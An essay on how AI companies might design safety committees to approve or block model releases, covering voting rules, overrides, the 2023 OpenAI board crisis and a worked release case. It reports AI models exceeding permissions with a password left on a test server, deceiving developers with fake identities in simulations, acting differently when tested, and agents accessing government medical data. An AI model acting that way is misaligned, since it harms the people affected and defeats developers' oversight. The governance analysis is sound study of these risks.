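In a two-two tie, the votes cancel out, and the odds that the model is safe are the same as before the vote. If those odds were nine to one, the company should hold the model back whenever a false approval would be more than nine times as bad as a false rejection. A false approval would be that much worse for almost any model that has crossed a capability threshold.

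### Ways out, and what they cost

| Cause of deadlock | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | An odd number of members | One absence makes the number even again |
| Even split | A casting vote for the chair | One person's judgment counts twice |
| No quorum, or a recusal | Named alternates | They must read every report, and whoever picks the alternate may pick the result |
| Endless requests for data | A time limit | Members who like the default can wait it out |
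| Any of these | Escalation to the board | Directors know less about the model and take longer to convene |

FERC has five seats, so its votes can tie when one is empty. The law firm Bracewell (2023) warned that the fifth seat might stay vacant for longer than in the past, and noted that FERC's chair controls the agenda but has no tie-breaking vote. At an AI company, the chief executive may appoint the committee's members. If ties lead to release, a chief executive who wants to launch can benefit from filling a vacancy slowly.

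A low quorum can let a minority of the committee approve a model. If three members of a five-member committee can meet and decide by majority, two votes are enough. Three members who are each right 70% of the time would approve 21.6% of unsafe models, compared with 16.3% for all five. The company can prevent this by requiring a fixed number of votes for approval instead of a share of those present, but an absence then has the same effect as a vote to reject. Under a four-of-five rule with one member missing, the other four must all agree, and the share of safe models they approve falls from 53% to 24%. A committee with a strict voting rule therefore needs alternates more than one with a lenient rule.

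Recusals could be worse than absences, because a rule requiring members who hold company shares to recuse themselves would exclude most of the committee at once. The alternates should include people from outside the company, or the replacements will have the same conflict of interest.

Escalation works best when it is slightly unpleasant for committee members. If they can send any hard case to the board without first voting and writing down their reasons, they will probably escalate too many.

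### Who gains from stalling

If a model stays unreleased until the committee approves it, members who oppose the launch benefit from delay. Requests for more data, like those OpenAI's board committee has made, may be worth the time they take, but they can also let opponents block a launch without having to defend a vote against it.

If the company releases the model unless the committee stops it, the people who want to launch benefit when the committee fails to decide. Daniel, who runs the tests, could deliver his report on the last afternoon. A member who favours the launch could miss the meeting and deny the committee a quorum. It would be hard to prove that either had done it on purpose.

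These need different remedies. Under a default of release, the clock should start only when every member has the complete reports, and should restart if the company changes the model. FERC's request for data in 2014 had a similar effect, since the 60 days ran from the operator's reply. Under a default of no release, a member who asks for another test should have to name the result that would change their vote and the date by which they expect it. FERC has a mild version of this duty, since it must explain why it hasn't decided a complaint after 180 days and estimate when it will.

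"No release" is the better default for a new model with dangerous abilities, mainly because a company can't undo a catastrophe by releasing later what it should have delayed. "Release unless stopped" makes sense for routine updates, and for repairs such as a filter that blocks a newly discovered way around the safeguards. If the committee takes a week to discuss that filter, customers spend the week using a version with weaker safeguards.

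### One person to stop, several to restart

A company can avoid some of these problems by making it easier to stop a model than to start it. Suppose five people are watching a model, and each has a 40% chance of noticing a real problem, independently of the others. If any one of them can stop the model, there is a 92% chance that they will stop it when there is a real problem. If three have to agree, the chance drops to 32%.

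The drawback is false alarms. If each person also has a 2% chance of mistakenly stopping the model in a given week, the company should expect a needless stop about every ten weeks. If each stop lasts six hours, the model is down for an average of about 35 minutes a week. A company could probably tolerate that for an internal model. It would be more harmful for a service that hospitals rely on, where switching to the previous model would usually be better than switching everything off.

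FERC doesn't work this way. In 2014, two commissioners thought the auction prices needed a closer look, but suspending the prices took three votes. If two votes had been enough, the same split would have led to an investigation.

Restarting a model should require more people than stopping it, because the staff involved are under more pressure by then. Work has stopped, a manager wants to know why, and the engineer who stopped it may be doubting the decision. If that engineer can also restart the model alone, the manager has only one person to persuade. Requiring several people to agree before OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 wouldn't have guaranteed a better decision, but it would have given someone an opportunity to mention the earlier warnings.

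The people voting on whether to restart a model should include someone from outside the team that wants it back, and they should have a short written account of what went wrong and what has changed since. They should also have to meet quickly, perhaps within a day, because staff will hesitate to stop a model if they expect it to stay off for two weeks.

The power to stop a launch can be abused. A member who loses a vote four to one on Monday could stop the launch on Tuesday for the same reason. One solution is to let each person stop a model immediately on new evidence. To stop it again on the same evidence, they would have to persuade the committee.

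### Overriding the advisers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't "filibuster", so if its advisers don't finish their review, the chief executive decides. This makes sense for urgent repairs, which slow or unreachable advisers shouldn't be able to block. But it also lets the chief executive decide on a launch that the advisers are still investigating. Three additions would make such an override safer.

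The first is the executive's written reason for rejecting the advice. The advisers should receive it before the override takes effect so that they can check its claims.

Notifying the board of an override is only useful if the board still has time to act. OpenAI's framework lets the board reverse a decision, which works for a model running on the company's servers but not for one whose weights have been published. So the company also needs a waiting period before an override takes effect, during which the board can step in.

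Suppose a committee of five has voted three to two against a release, which leaves about a 20% chance that the model is unsafe. Suppose a false approval would cost $1 billion and waiting three days for the board to decide would cost $1 million. The expected loss from releasing immediately is about $200 million. Ignoring the chance that the board wrongly blocks a safe model, the wait is worthwhile if the board has at least a one in 200 chance of stopping an unsafe one.

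The waiting period should apply only to overrides in favour of release. An executive should be able to hold back a model at once, even if the advisers approved it. Urgent repairs need an exception too, but executives may be tempted to call every launch urgent. The board could discourage this by reviewing each use of the exception afterwards.

### November 2023: a power the board couldn't use

All these procedures assume that people will comply when a board uses its formal power. On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four days later it agreed to take him back.

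The board had made Mira Murati interim chief executive, but it replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of Twitch, after she quickly began working to bring Altman back. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to run a new AI department. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a 中国企业家杂志 feature on Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, reports that Murati signed first and that Ilya Sutskever, the director who had told Altman he was fired, also signed. Most of the directors who had voted to fire Altman left the board.

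People disagree about why the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman was reversed, but nobody seriously disputes that the board had the right to make it. The law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of witnesses, found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", according to the summary OpenAI published.

WilmerHale's findings suggest that the directors handled the firing badly. They acted on a short timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They expected the firing to ease management problems and didn't foresee that it would destabilise the company. Although the timetable was short, Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. WilmerHale was working for a committee of the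 new board, and OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's review.

Toner and McCauley (2024), two of the directors who lost their seats, conclude in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and could offer its staff new jobs, and many employees had a financial stake in the company's success. But some employees may simply have liked Altman, or distrusted a board that gave them one vague sentence of explanation.

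Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without Altman, which suggests that the company depended too heavily on him for any board to remove him suddenly. But her own choices were part of the reason. Helen Toner, a director, testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would win without realising that she was the one who decided it.

The board may also have been wrong about Altman. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, WilmerHale found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he hadn't tried to deceive the directors. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, and Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Newsday (2026). The judge dismissed Musk's lawsuit, but the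 case was about OpenAI's conversion into a business, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the firing.

These explanations are compatible, and the default outcome connects them. If the board and the staff failed to agree, most of the staff would move to Microsoft, leaving the nonprofit in control of a company with almost no employees. AI development would continue at Microsoft, which had no duty to the nonprofit's mission. The directors therefore had more to lose from each day of deadlock than Altman did. Better preparation might have won over some employees, but the board would still have needed most of them to keep working there.

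Investors, by contrast, worry that nobody can overrule a company's guardians. *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk* compares OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker, whose independent directors clashed with its owner, Unilever. The paper argues that regulators shouldn't expect most firms to appoint such guardians voluntarily unless there is a "kill switch" for overriding them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft improvised an override in four days. A formal override, with written reasons and a waiting period, would at least have given both sides time to explain themselves.

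The crisis is weak evidence about whether a board can block a launch. WilmerHale found that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, and a two-week delay to a model is much easier for employees to accept than a new chief executive. A board committee that regularly uses small powers, such as requiring another test, gets staff used to complying. Before using a larger power, it should know what it will tell employees that day, who will carry out the order, and what it will do if they refuse.

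## A committee design, tested on a hard case

OpenAI's directors had the power to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, but they had no plan for the days that followed. A company can decide how its safety committee will work before a launch is in dispute. Researchers have published several partial designs, and in September 2026 OpenAI added one for its own training runs.

### Existing proposals

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier divide the problem into five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal form, members, decision process and resources. They list options for each but make few firm recommendations, because they think most of the answers depend on the company.

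Their examples include some quick failures. Google shut down an outside advisory council a week after announcing it, amid protests over two of its members. Nine of the 11 members of Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, was the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues knew of that could bind its company. It is legally separate from Meta, which funds it several years ahead through a trust. The researchers expect few AI companies to accept such a powerful body, and they think making an internal board's decisions legally binding is very difficult, perhaps impossible. Even an outside board with a contract can't force a company to obey, since the company would at worst be liable for breaking the contract.

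In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett proposes a team that checks decisions instead of making them. The proposal draws on the Three Lines Model, which is popular in banking. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) had already applied it to AI. The model separates the staff who build and sell products, the specialists who advise and challenge them, and the internal auditors, who report to the board of directors instead of to executives. Schuett warns that auditing slows work down, that executives can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can spot bad practices.

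How much an audit delays a release depends on what it examines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, find that audits of a model's behaviour give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest and delay releases the most. Audits of governance, including release gates and overrides, cost less and barely delay releases. For example, an auditor could check once a year whether staff had sent the safety committee every model it should have seen.

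The primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* comes closest to proposing a committee that makes deployment decisions, though only for internal deployment. A team of employees would test each model, restrict access to it and write a report. A separate board of outside experts, or eventually government officials, would then decide whether staff may use the model, and if so, which staff and for what. The board could also order outside assessments and audit who has access. The primer notes that a company might still overrule or disband such a board, and cites OpenAI's experience in 2023.

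OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines require a formal challenge to the safety case for a training run. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, another staff member looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist each hold a veto. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert, the run pauses automatically.

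Requiring an answer improves on an ordinary devil's advocate, whom a busy team can ignore. The three vetoes provide less protection than they seem to, because all three people are senior managers reading the same documents. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

| Proposal | Who would act | Would they decide on deployment? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | An ethics board inside or outside the company | Possibly | Leaves most choices to the company |
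| Schuett; Gomez and colleagues | Internal auditors | No | Someone else must make the decision |
| *AI Behind Closed Doors* | A board of outsiders, with a staff team | Yes, for internal use | The company may overrule the board |
| OpenAI's guidelines | Senior leaders, each with a veto | No, only on training runs | No outsider has a veto |

### Reading a safety case

OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because it is harder to argue rigorously that an AI model is safe than that an aircraft or nuclear plant is. Even an imperfect safety case can help a committee, since whoever writes it has to explain how the evidence is supposed to show that the model is safe.

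Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new model as a coding agent. The safety case rests on three claims: the model stays within its instructions, a monitor would catch it if it didn't, and its sandbox would contain it if the monitor failed. Each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong. If any one of them is enough to prevent harm and their errors are independent, all three fail together once in 8,000 cases. If the company needs all three to be true, the argument fails 14% of the time.

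A committee member can therefore ask what would happen if a given claim were false, and what could make two claims false at once. OpenAI's underestimate of its model did the latter before the Hugging Face break-in.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends treating anything that undermines a claim in the safety case as an incident. The committee then gets most of its triggers for withdrawal from the safety case, which it already has.

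### The assembled design

The design below is an illustration for a large AI company, which would have to adjust the numbers with experience. The committee has five voting members, few enough to convene within a day: a security specialist who runs separate tests, two employees from outside the product teams, and two outsiders who own no shares in the company. Each has a named alternate who receives the same papers, so that an absence doesn't count as a vote against. Two or three analysts work only for the committee, because part-time members can't search the raw results themselves.

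The committee reviews a new model before its first internal run, since harm can begin at that stage. It also reviews every new flagship release, any deployment of a model that has crossed a capability threshold, and any plan to publish weights. Any two members can require a review of something else, so an executive can't avoid one by labelling a launch "routine".

Before testing starts, staff file a list of the tests and what counts as a pass, so that nobody can lower the standard later. Before the vote, members receive the safety case, the dissent report with the team's answer, the raw results and any outside assessor's unredacted findings. The review period starts only once they have everything, so that a late report doesn't leave them less time to read it.

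Warnings from employees also go straight to the committee. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about weak security months before the company's models went rogue, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. A committee that relied on those executives for information would probably never have seen the emails.

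Each member first sends the analysts a sealed vote, with an estimate of the risk and a reason, so that nobody follows the chair. The members then meet, the chair speaks last, and they vote again simultaneously. Anyone may propose a narrower release, so a member with one specific worry doesn't have to block the whole release.

| Decision | Votes needed | If the committee doesn't decide |
|---|---|---|
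| Routine update | None, unless two members call it in | The update goes ahead |
| First internal run in isolation, or a flagship model below every threshold | Three of five | The model stays off |
| Model that has crossed a capability threshold | Four of five | The model stays off |
| Publishing the weights of such a model, or another irreversible step | Four of five, plus an outside assessor who has run separate tests | The company doesn't take the step |

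The outside assessor in the last row is a substitute for unanimity. If the original five-member example added an assessor who had a veto and was as accurate as the specialist, the company would approve 0.31% of unsafe models, close to the 0.24% under unanimity. But it would approve 48% of safe models instead of 17%.

Three votes are enough to provisionally approve a model that has crossed a threshold, if the limits cut the possible harm much more than the benefit. The approval expires after 30 days so that it can't become permanent by default, and the committee must name the test that will answer the open question. The committee can't provisionally approve irreversible steps.

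While a model stays off, the company can keep selling its predecessor. The Sun Journal reports that OpenAI similarly agreed, before launching GPT-4o in 2024, to launch an earlier version that staff had already tested if the tests found anything alarming. A fallback like this lets the launch event go ahead, which removes one reason to approve the riskier model.

The chief executive can hold back any model immediately, because a mistaken stop does little harm. To release a model against the committee's vote, the executive must give the committee written reasons, wait three days so that the reasons can be checked, and then persuade four fifths of the board's safety committee. Schuett and colleagues likewise suggest that directors should need as large a majority to overrule an ethics board as the ethics board had for its decision. The company could also include this procedure in the safety framework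 that California requires it to publish, so that ignoring a vote would risk a penalty.

### Appointment and removal

Sitting members nominate candidates and the board's safety committee appoints them, so the chief executive doesn't make the choice and members can't simply appoint their friends. Members serve one three-year term and can't be reappointed, so they don't need to please anyone to keep their seats. The terms end in different years, so a new board can't replace everyone at once. If a seat becomes vacant, the alternate fills it immediately, because an executive might otherwise benefit from the vacancy.

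Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, and that members should never be removed for their substantive decisions. In this design, removal requires the votes of four fifths of the board's safety committee and one of a few grounds written down in advance, such as leaking secrets or repeatedly missing meetings.

The written grounds matter because people can disagree sharply afterwards about what the rules were. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety staff whom OpenAI had just fired, say in a letter to its oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they acted within the company's norms at the time. They warn that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". This is their account, and OpenAI alleges a breach of trust. But a committee member who is unsure what the rules allow may well stay quiet.

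The design also protects employees on the committee in their ordinary jobs, since the company could fire them from those jobs without removing them from the committee. The company must get the board committee's agreement before dismissing or demoting a member during the term or for a year afterwards. Outside members' fees are set aside for the whole term, so the company can't pressure them by threatening to withhold payment.

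### Forty-eight hours

Suppose a rival releases a new model at nine on Tuesday morning, and the chief executive wants to release the company's own model in response by nine on Thursday. That model has crossed the threshold for cyberattack capability, so a full release needs four of the committee's five votes. The safety case is ready because staff wrote most of it while the model was still in training. One member, Peter, is in hospital, so his alternate takes his seat.

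Daniel's team has run three test suites. The model passed the first two, which covered biological weapons and users who try to get around its safeguards. In the third, it worked alone on 400 long tasks. The company had decided beforehand that the model would fail if it exceeded its permissions in more than two of them, and it did so in five. In four of those, it used a password that a tester had left on the server by mistake.

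Daniel thinks these four are faults in the test, which would leave one violation, few enough to pass. Ruth, who wrote the dissent report, replies that the test was meant to catch a model using a password nobody gave it. Both readings are reasonable, but the company has to show that the model is safe, so the committee can't count the suite as a pass.

The sealed votes arrive on Tuesday evening. Three members would approve the full release. The other two would not, and both give the passwords as their reason, so the members know to spend the meeting on the passwords.

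Daniel offers to repeat the test overnight, but one night's results would prove very little. Each task takes about a day, and he can run only 60 at a time. To be about 95% confident that the model exceeds its permissions in fewer than one in 200 tasks, he would need about 600 tasks without a violation, which would take ten days.

At Wednesday's meeting, the full release again gets three votes and fails. Maria then proposes releasing the model as a chatbot, without the ability to run programs or work on its own, while Daniel repeats the test. The committee approves this four to one by lunchtime, most of a day before Thursday's deadline. The approval lasts 30 days, but ends immediately if anyone finds a way to restore the blocked functions. The chief executive could still appeal to the board, but the three-day wait would run past the deadline.

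The arithmetic supports Maria. In the five-member example, the odds that the model was safe were 21 to one after a three-to-two vote for approval. If releasing an unsafe model would again cost $1 billion, and delaying a safe one for two weeks would cost $10 million, the expected loss is about $45 million for a full release and $9.5 million for waiting. If the chatbot keeps half of the full release's benefit and a twentieth of its harm, its expected loss is about $7 million.

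### The same case under other bodies

With an advisory body, the chief executive could have decided by Tuesday night. A careful chief executive might also have chosen the chatbot. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and there is no public sign that a binding vote forced it to. But a chief executive who wanted to match the rival could have truthfully said that most of the advisers agreed.

A simple majority would have approved the full release. Without alternates, the result would also have depended on who was ill. If Peter had been one of the three supporters, the vote would have been two to two.

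The table shows the average loss per model over many such decisions, assuming the same costs and that one model in ten is unsafe. The chief executive in the first row again overrules one refusal in eight, and the last column uses the earlier example of a shared test report.

| Who decides | After a three-to-two vote | Average loss, independent evidence | Average loss, shared report |
|---|---|---|---|
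| Chief executive with advisers | Full release | $28 million | $37 million |
| Simple majority | Full release | $18 million | $28 million |
| The design | Limited release | $7 million | $26 million |
| Nobody; every model waits two weeks for more tests | No release yet | $9 million | $9 million |

When the evidence is independent, the design does well mostly because it handles close votes sensibly. Out of 1,000 models, 291 would get exactly three votes, and 13 of those would be unsafe. A majority rule would release all 291 in full and a strict four-of-five rule would hold them all back, while the design would release each to some customers in a form that can do less damage.

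### What would still break it

The last column of the table shows that the design performs poorly when all the members rely on the same report. The committee then does only slightly better than a simple majority, and the company would lose less by delaying every model. Sealed votes and alternates can't correct a mistake by the testers that every member has relied on, so a company should be most reluctant to give up the separate tests by the security specialist and the outside assessor.

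Even separate tests can miss the same danger if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Jackson reports that in September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed to have detected that it was in a simulation, but the institute still found the attacks worrying, partly because Astra also attacked targets it had described as real. A model that behaved well only in simulations would be more dangerous than Astra, and it could pass every test suite in the Tuesday case.

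A determined owner could defeat the design without breaking its voting rules, perhaps most easily by reorganising the staff who supply the evidence. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that strong leaders in each field reported to its head of safety. The new arrangement may work well, but a committee that depends on such a team should be told about a reorganisation beforehand and be able to object.

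An owner with enough votes could also abolish the committee. A company can make this slower and more embarrassing by requiring 60 days' public notice of any change to the committee's rules. That would give employees, customers and regulators time to react, but an owner willing to accept their reaction could still go ahead.

Too many reviews would do the damage more gradually. Major model releases come roughly every 110 days, by an estimate Gomez and colleagues cite, so launches alone would be manageable. First internal runs, wider access and called-in updates could add dozens more reviews. An outside member with ten hours a week can do about 26 serious reviews a year if each takes 20 hours. With 52 reviews, each gets only ten hours, and members will increasingly accept whatever Daniel recommends.

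The committee should therefore be able to move a class of decisions into the routine row once it has reviewed, say, 20 of them without a surprise. Internal auditors could then check a random sample of the decisions it no longer reviews.

### Whether a company should decide at all

Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. He objects to private companies making that decision partly because of OpenAI's record. The company had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and it apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. His broader argument applies to any developer. Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and competitors don't have to hold back when one company does.

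No voting rule inside a company fully solves this. Much of the harm from a false approval would fall on people who never agreed to the risk, and the committee in this design answers to the company's directors, not to them. The British institute's results on Astra also came out more than three weeks after the model's release, too late to affect the decision to launch it.

OpenAI accepts part of the argument. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports strengthening public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment, though evaluating a model is a smaller power than deciding whether to release it.

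The best reply to Jackson is that a government regulator would still need companies to have good internal committees. The EU already requires frontier developers to have a safety policy like OpenAI's (Fortune, 2026), but the companies write and apply these policies themselves. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies arrange assessments of their own risk management and report the results to their boards. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework relies on the company's own risk assessments, which cover internal models only in some cases. An agency that reviewed public releases would learn little about a model that staff had been using for months unless someone inside the company had kept a proper record.

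Regulators also can't respond quickly enough to make some decisions. If a model escapes its sandbox at night, someone at the company has to stop it.

This reply shows that internal committees would still be necessary under Jackson's system, but it doesn't show that they should have the final say. The case for a government veto is strongest for irreversible steps, where a company's mistake could harm millions of people. But government agencies can face political pressure, as the FDA did over hydroxychloroquine, so an agency's approval should be required in addition to the committee's vote. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that officials could "vet and veto certain decisions" once models become a matter of national security. In this design, an agency could take over the outside assessor's role in the last row of the voting table, and the company would have to send it the safety case, the votes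 and every dissent.
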